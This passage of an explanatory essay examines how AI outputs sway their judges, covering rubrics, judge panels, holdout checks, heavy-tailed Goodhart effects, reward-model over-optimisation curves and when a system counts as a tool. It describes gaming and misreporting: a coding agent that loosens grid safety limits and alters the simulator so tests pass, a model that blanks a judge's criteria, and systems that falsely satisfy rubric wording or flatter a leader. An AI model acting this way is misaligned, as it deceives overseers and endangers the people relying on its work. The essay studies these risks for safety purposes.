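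A *fixed rubric* is a list of criteria written before the judge sees any outputs. For the bridge, one criterion might be whether the report includes the number of missing readings. The smooth report would then lose points, and the criterion would stay in place even after a year of smooth reports. But a system can learn to satisfy the wording of a rubric, such as by falsely stating that no readings are missing. A rubric also doesn't protect against omissions that its author didn't think of.

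Using a *fresh judge* for each report, either another person or a new session with a model, prevents one report from making the judgment of the next more generous. It doesn't correct mistakes that all the judges make, and no single judge reads enough reports to notice what all the reports leave out.

Several judges can outvote one whom a text has swayed, if they don't all make the same mistake. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Discussion among the judges added nothing. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who disagreed with the other two gave up a correct view 26% of the time and a wrong view 18% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

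Even different models often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that no panel that took the median verdict was clearly better than its best single member. In 82 of the 83 cases examined where one judge was confidently wrong, the median verdict of three other models was the same wrong answer.

A developer can also keep a second judge whose scores never enter training. This doesn't reduce the reward for swaying the first judge, but it can reveal when this happens. Kenton's team used the correct answers as this kind of check, and saw accuracy fall while the reward rose. For bridge reports, an engineer with the inspection file could score one report in a hundred. If the reviewer's average score rose from 6 to 8 while the engineer's fell from 7 to 5, the developer would know that training had gone wrong.

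The engineer is useful because she has different evidence, whereas a second reviewer would have the same two pages. The developer must also avoid acting too directly on her marks. If he trains 20 versions of the system and releases the one she rates highest, versions that happen to exploit her mistakes gain an advantage.

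## When influence is small enough for a system to count as a tool

None of these designs gives a developer a perfect judge, so some swaying will usually remain. Since every scored output acts on its judge, whether to treat a system as a tool depends on how little of its success comes from swaying the judge.

### Two views of ordinary work

Most jobs that people give AI systems are like translating a letter. The system finishes within seconds, one person reads the result, and the next letter is unrelated. A translation might gain a little from a pleasant style, but there is no later stage to prepare for and no future benefit from winning the reader over. On this view, the translation's influence on its reader is real but too small to worry about.

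Much of this view comes from K. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected to treating every very capable AI as a mind that maximises a utility function. He described AI systems by how people produce them and what they do, which is mostly to provide services by performing tasks. Shah (2019), in a summary with the same title, explains that developers would optimise such services for specific, bounded tasks, such as translation or medical diagnosis. A later essay, *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, adds that current systems apply their intelligence when somebody prompts them, and that training selected them for task performance, not for survival.

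This is a good reason to doubt that a translator will develop a drive to stay switched on. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the translator will learn to sway its judges, because somebody has to measure task performance, and training on that measurement also selects for anything else that raises the score.

The opposing view is that influence grows with capability and selection, so an amount that is negligible today may not stay so. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a mathematical version of this view in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They call an objective consequentialist if it evaluates outcomes, and deontological if it evaluates the system's actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people. They consider an agent that knows its environment well and maximises an imperfect consequentialist objective. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent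 will do worse than one that acts at random, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want.

In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so the tests still pass. An incompetent agent couldn't do this, since nobody would accept its code.

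Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' law. If some of the policies that looked equally good beforehand are in fact better than others, then some objective and some limited amount of optimisation pressure will give a better result than no optimisation, however little the designer can say about what people want. The theorem doesn't determine how much pressure is right.

The main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. A looser version assumes that outcomes fall into groups with unrelated values. Human preferences are more orderly than that, and a system that can only write two pages about a bridge can reach far fewer outcomes than the grid agent. The theorem is therefore better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in ordinary work.

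### Quality plus swaying

A simple model puts numbers on the disagreement. Suppose a system writes many drafts and the operator keeps the one with the highest score. Each draft's score is

$$S = Q + B$$

where $Q$ is its quality and $B$ is its swaying figure. Measure both from their averages, so that the average draft has $Q = 0$ and $B = 0$. A draft with a negative $B$ makes a worse impression than the average draft of the same quality. Assume also that $Q$ and $B$ are independent and follow normal distributions with standard deviations $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_B$. The average quality of drafts that score $s$ is then

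$$\mathbb{E}(Q \mid S = s) = s \cdot \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

The fraction is quality's share of the variance in scores, because the variances of independent quantities add up. If the distributions are normal, the same share applies to every score, however extreme.

Let $\sigma_Q = 1$ and $\sigma_B = 0.5$, so that quality varies twice as much as swaying. Quality's share is $1/1.25$, or 80%. The standard deviation of the scores is $\sqrt{1.25} \approx 1.12$. The best of 1,000 normal draws averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft scores about 3.6 on average, of which about 2.9 is quality and 0.7 is swaying.

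A judge who could not be swayed would have picked a draft with a quality of 3.24, so the operator loses about a tenth of the possible gain to swaying. If the operator asks for a million drafts instead, the winner has about 4.3 units of quality and 1.1 of swaying. Swaying has grown, as Marklund and colleagues would expect, but quality has grown four times as much. Even when the judge is much easier to sway, with $\sigma_B = 2$, the draft picked from 1,000 still has 1.4 units of quality, along with 5.8 of swaying.

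In this model, more selection always improves quality. This favours the view that influence is negligible, at least for a judge whose susceptibility to being swayed by drafts varies little.

### When a few drafts sway the judge enormously

Extreme values are very rare under a normal distribution but much more common under a *heavy-tailed* one, where the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value rises. Such a distribution could describe a judge who is hard to sway with most texts but has a few blind spots that let a text gain an enormous number of points.

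Keep $Q$ as before, and keep the mean of $B$ at 0 and its standard deviation at 0.5. But let the chance that $B$ exceeds a large value $x$ fall roughly in proportion to $1/x^3$. (The exact distribution is $B = (P - 1.5)/\sqrt{3}$, where $P$ is at least 1 and exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$.) The average quality of the winning draft is then approximately:

| Number of drafts | Quality if swaying is normal | Quality if swaying is heavy-tailed |
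| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3 | less than 0.1 |

With 16 drafts, the winner is usually a good report under either distribution. With a million, one draft gains so much from a blind spot in the judge, about 77 units of swaying on average, that it wins whatever its quality. Selecting the winner is then no better than picking a draft at random.

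In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the error in a score is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavy tail, raising the minimum score for accepting a draft eventually yields no gain in quality. They also prove that if the error is independent and has a light enough tail, quality keeps rising with the minimum score, as long as quality has no upper limit.

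The usual penalty for drifting far from the starting model doesn't solve the problem. Kwa and colleagues show that when scores are heavy-tailed, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model by the standard measure of distance. It behaves normally almost all the time and very occasionally produces an output with an enormous score. Because such outputs weren't extremely rare in the starting model, making them slightly more common adds little to the distance.

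To see whether real reward models' scores have heavy tails, they examined two open models' scores for random text and one model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normal in most of the tests. A search for extreme scores found only modest ones, on texts that the language model would almost never have written. These results are encouraging, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and the distribution of scores is only indirect evidence about the distribution of errors.

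Light tails also don't guarantee a good result if the amount of sway depends on an output's quality. In one of their examples, a judge assesses very good and very bad outputs perfectly but makes large random errors on middling ones. Her errors average zero at every level of quality. Strong selection still picks middling outputs, because only those can score far above their true quality. The three bridge reports also break the independence assumption, since the best one sways the reviewer least.

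### Measured curves

*Over-optimisation* means that a system's score keeps rising while its quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using a large reward model in place of human raters and treating its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, optimised language models against the smaller models, and scored the results with the large one.

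True quality first rose and then fell. When the system picked the best of $n$ drafts, the curve closely followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

where $d$ measures how far selection has moved the outputs from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

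Under the formula, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If quality peaked at 100 drafts, it would take about 5 million drafts to lose the whole gain, so a developer who selects from slightly too many drafts loses little. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so quality declined less under heavy selection.

The model with independent, normally distributed swaying can't produce such a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to reward models that fail on texts unlike their training data. For instance, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that error and quality are dependent, though they can't rule out that the reward models in that experiment had heavy tails.

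A language model with 6 billion parameters over-optimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion, and quality peaked at almost the same distance from the initial model. This seems to count against the view that influence grows with capability. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of models that are now very old, and they warn that their curves may stop holding once systems can deliberately manipulate the judge.

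Later work has found the pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimisation as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models by letting each pick the best of up to 405 answers. All three models' own scores rose with the number of answers. The ordinary reward model gave the highest scores, but the model that stood in for human raters scored the ordinary model's choices lowest.

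The newest curves come from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, who asked how much optimisation a given amount of rating data can support. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, let each choose among up to 8,192 answers, and recorded the highest true quality it reached. In their law, the gain over the starting model grows roughly as

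$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted distance from the starting model ($d^2$ in the earlier notation). Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimisation brings no further gain and may do harm. For best-of-$n$ selection, $K$ is close to $\ln n - 1$, so a developer who wants to choose among twice as many drafts needs roughly twice as many comparisons. The returns are small. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

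The law fitted well, though for the smallest reward models it was indistinguishable in the data from growth proportional to $\log M$. Aouad and colleagues liken the process to choosing among independent normal draws with noisy information, which is close to the simple model of quality plus swaying. They needed to know the true quality to find each peak.

A more serious limitation of all these experiments, for judged outputs, is that the model that defines true quality is itself a judge that reads only the text. If it overrates a confident tone, the experiment counts confidence as quality. The curves therefore measure how far a reward model departs from its raters, but not how far the raters depart from the facts. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this second gap. The bridge reviewer's mistake about the missing readings is an example of it, so a reward model could imitate her perfectly, show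 no over-optimisation, and still score the smooth report higher.

### What sets the size

The model and the experiments point to five things that determine how much swaying a winning output contains.

*Optimisation pressure* is the most obvious factor, but its effect depends on how the swaying is distributed. In Wahi's work with model judges, a search found a flaw that nobody had thought to look for. A model was rewriting a judge's instructions to bring the judge's ratings of code closer to human ratings. It replaced all the criteria with a placeholder. The judge then stopped returning ratings, and the software filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. Because 3 was close to the human average, the typical error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, and the system kept the empty instructions. Wahi concludes that such a loop selects for a judge's errors instead of averaging them out.

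That search succeeded partly because it could replace the whole text. The range of allowed outputs limits which blind spots a system can reach, as with an oracle that has to choose from a short list. Allowing only small edits to the criteria would have ruled out the placeholder.

Independent evidence directly reduces the variation in swaying by making the judge less susceptible. If access to the inspection file halved $\sigma_B$ from 0.5 to 0.25, the best of 1,000 drafts would contain about 3.1 units of quality and 0.2 of swaying, which is nearly three quarters less swaying than before.

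The model covers only one act of reading, so it leaves out *persistence*, such as a gradual loosening of the reviewer's standards. Users can also become less careful even when the system doesn't flatter them. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them. A judge who checks less has less independent evidence, even if the file is still on her desk.

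Influence also depends on whether the system models the judge. A system that varies its drafts at random may need a million attempts to hit a rare blind spot. If it can work out what the judge overlooks, it may hit the blind spot with its first draft, and limiting the number of drafts then no longer limits the pressure on the judge. This is probably the best argument that influence grows with capability, and the curves from older models provide little evidence about it.

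### Four cases

These factors can make a system harmless in one job and worrying in another:

| | Route planner | Translation | Bridge report | Strategy memo for a head of state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure | Exhaustive search on predicted time | Training on many ratings | Training on thousands of marks | Few marks, after much earlier training |
| Outputs allowed | Routes on a map | Renderings of one text | Two pages of free text | Almost anything |
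| Judge's own evidence | Arrival time | Full if she reads both languages | None without the inspection file | Other advisers, slow and disputed results |
| Lasting effects | Driving habits and traffic | Few | Her standards | The leader's aims and later decisions |
| Model of the judge | Unnecessary | Of limited use | Useful | Almost part of the job |

A route planner searches intensively for a route with a short predicted travel time, and the driver's opinion plays no part in the calculation. The driver also finds out within the hour whether the prediction was right. Swaying is close to zero, so this is the clearest case of a tool.

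The planner's effect on the world can still be large. Gwern notes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that drivers who follow Google Maps or Waze change the traffic, and that choosing the best route for each driver separately can make everybody slower. If the planner's score doesn't depend on these changes, they are side effects. But if the company trained the planner on how closely its predicted arrival times matched the real ones, it could raise its score by sending people along slow roads where the traffic never varies. The essay attributes to Bostrom the general worry that a system can make its questions easier to answer by making the world simpler.

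How much a translation can influence its judge depends almost entirely on who the judge is. A bilingual reviewer can compare it with the original sentence by sentence, so it has little influence on her. A customer who reads only one of the languages can't notice a missing clause, and may prefer a fluent mistranslation to an awkward but accurate sentence. She is then in much the same position as the bridge reviewer. Translation is a standard example of a bounded service, but bounding the task only limits what the system may write and doesn't help the customer tell whether the translation is faithful.

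The bridge report is an intermediate case because its weakness comes mostly from what the reviewer can't see. If the reviewer were an engineer with the inspection file, the same system would be much closer to a tool.

An AI-written policy memo to a head of state does badly on almost every factor that would help it count as a tool. The leader can't see what would have happened under another policy, and the results of the chosen one may take years to arrive. A good adviser has to understand the reader, and that understanding also makes flattery easier. The memo may also change what the leader wants, in which case even a later, better-informed judgment of it would reflect its influence.

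A leader reads few memos and nobody trains a model on her reactions, which reduces the pressure from her as a judge. But the model may already have habits learned from millions of other people's ratings. Whether the influence is small enough also depends on the stakes of the judgment. An extra half point for a well-turned phrase hardly matters in a translated letter, but it could decide between two nearly equal arguments about going to war.

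### A degree or a threshold

If being a tool is a matter of degree, a developer can measure and report it. In the simple model, the natural measure is swaying's share of the variation in scores, which is 20% when $\sigma_Q = 1$ and $\sigma_B = 0.5$. The developer would then include the conditions in a safety claim, such as "swaying adds less than a quarter of a point to the winning draft's score when the system writes up to 100 drafts for reviewers who have the inspection file." An engineer could test this claim with spot checks.

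A claim that a system shifts its judge's scores by a quarter of a point is narrow, and somebody still has to decide whether that shift is acceptable. Buyers, insurers and regulators usually need a yes or a no. A threshold gives them one and lets them focus on systems that write memos instead of on route planners.

People may mistakenly treat the threshold as a property of the system alone and forget that it also depends on the judge. A translation system may count as a tool when its judges are bilingual reviewers but not when they are customers who read only one language, even though its weights are identical. A bridge system may count as a tool in January and no longer count as one in December because the reviewer has stopped opening the file. After either change, it no longer follows that the system has no reason to mislead us because it is a tool.

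Extrapolation is a further problem for any threshold. In the example with heavy tails, a developer who tested the best of 16 drafts would find an average quality of 1.5, against 1.6 if swaying were normally distributed. Detecting that difference would take a large, careful study. If the developer then certified the system and an operator asked it for 1,000 drafts, quality would be 0.7 instead of 2.9. Tests under weak pressure can therefore reveal very little about quality under strong pressure, and a system that models its judge can apply strong pressure without writing extra drafts.

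It seems best to measure influence as a matter of degree and to use thresholds only for particular decisions. A certificate that a system counts as a tool would cover the system, its judge, its permitted outputs and the greatest optimisation pressure tested, and it would lapse if any of these changed. Renewing it would take almost no work for a route planner, but it is hard to see what test a developer could run to get even a first certificate for the strategy memo, because nobody has the equivalent of the inspection file.
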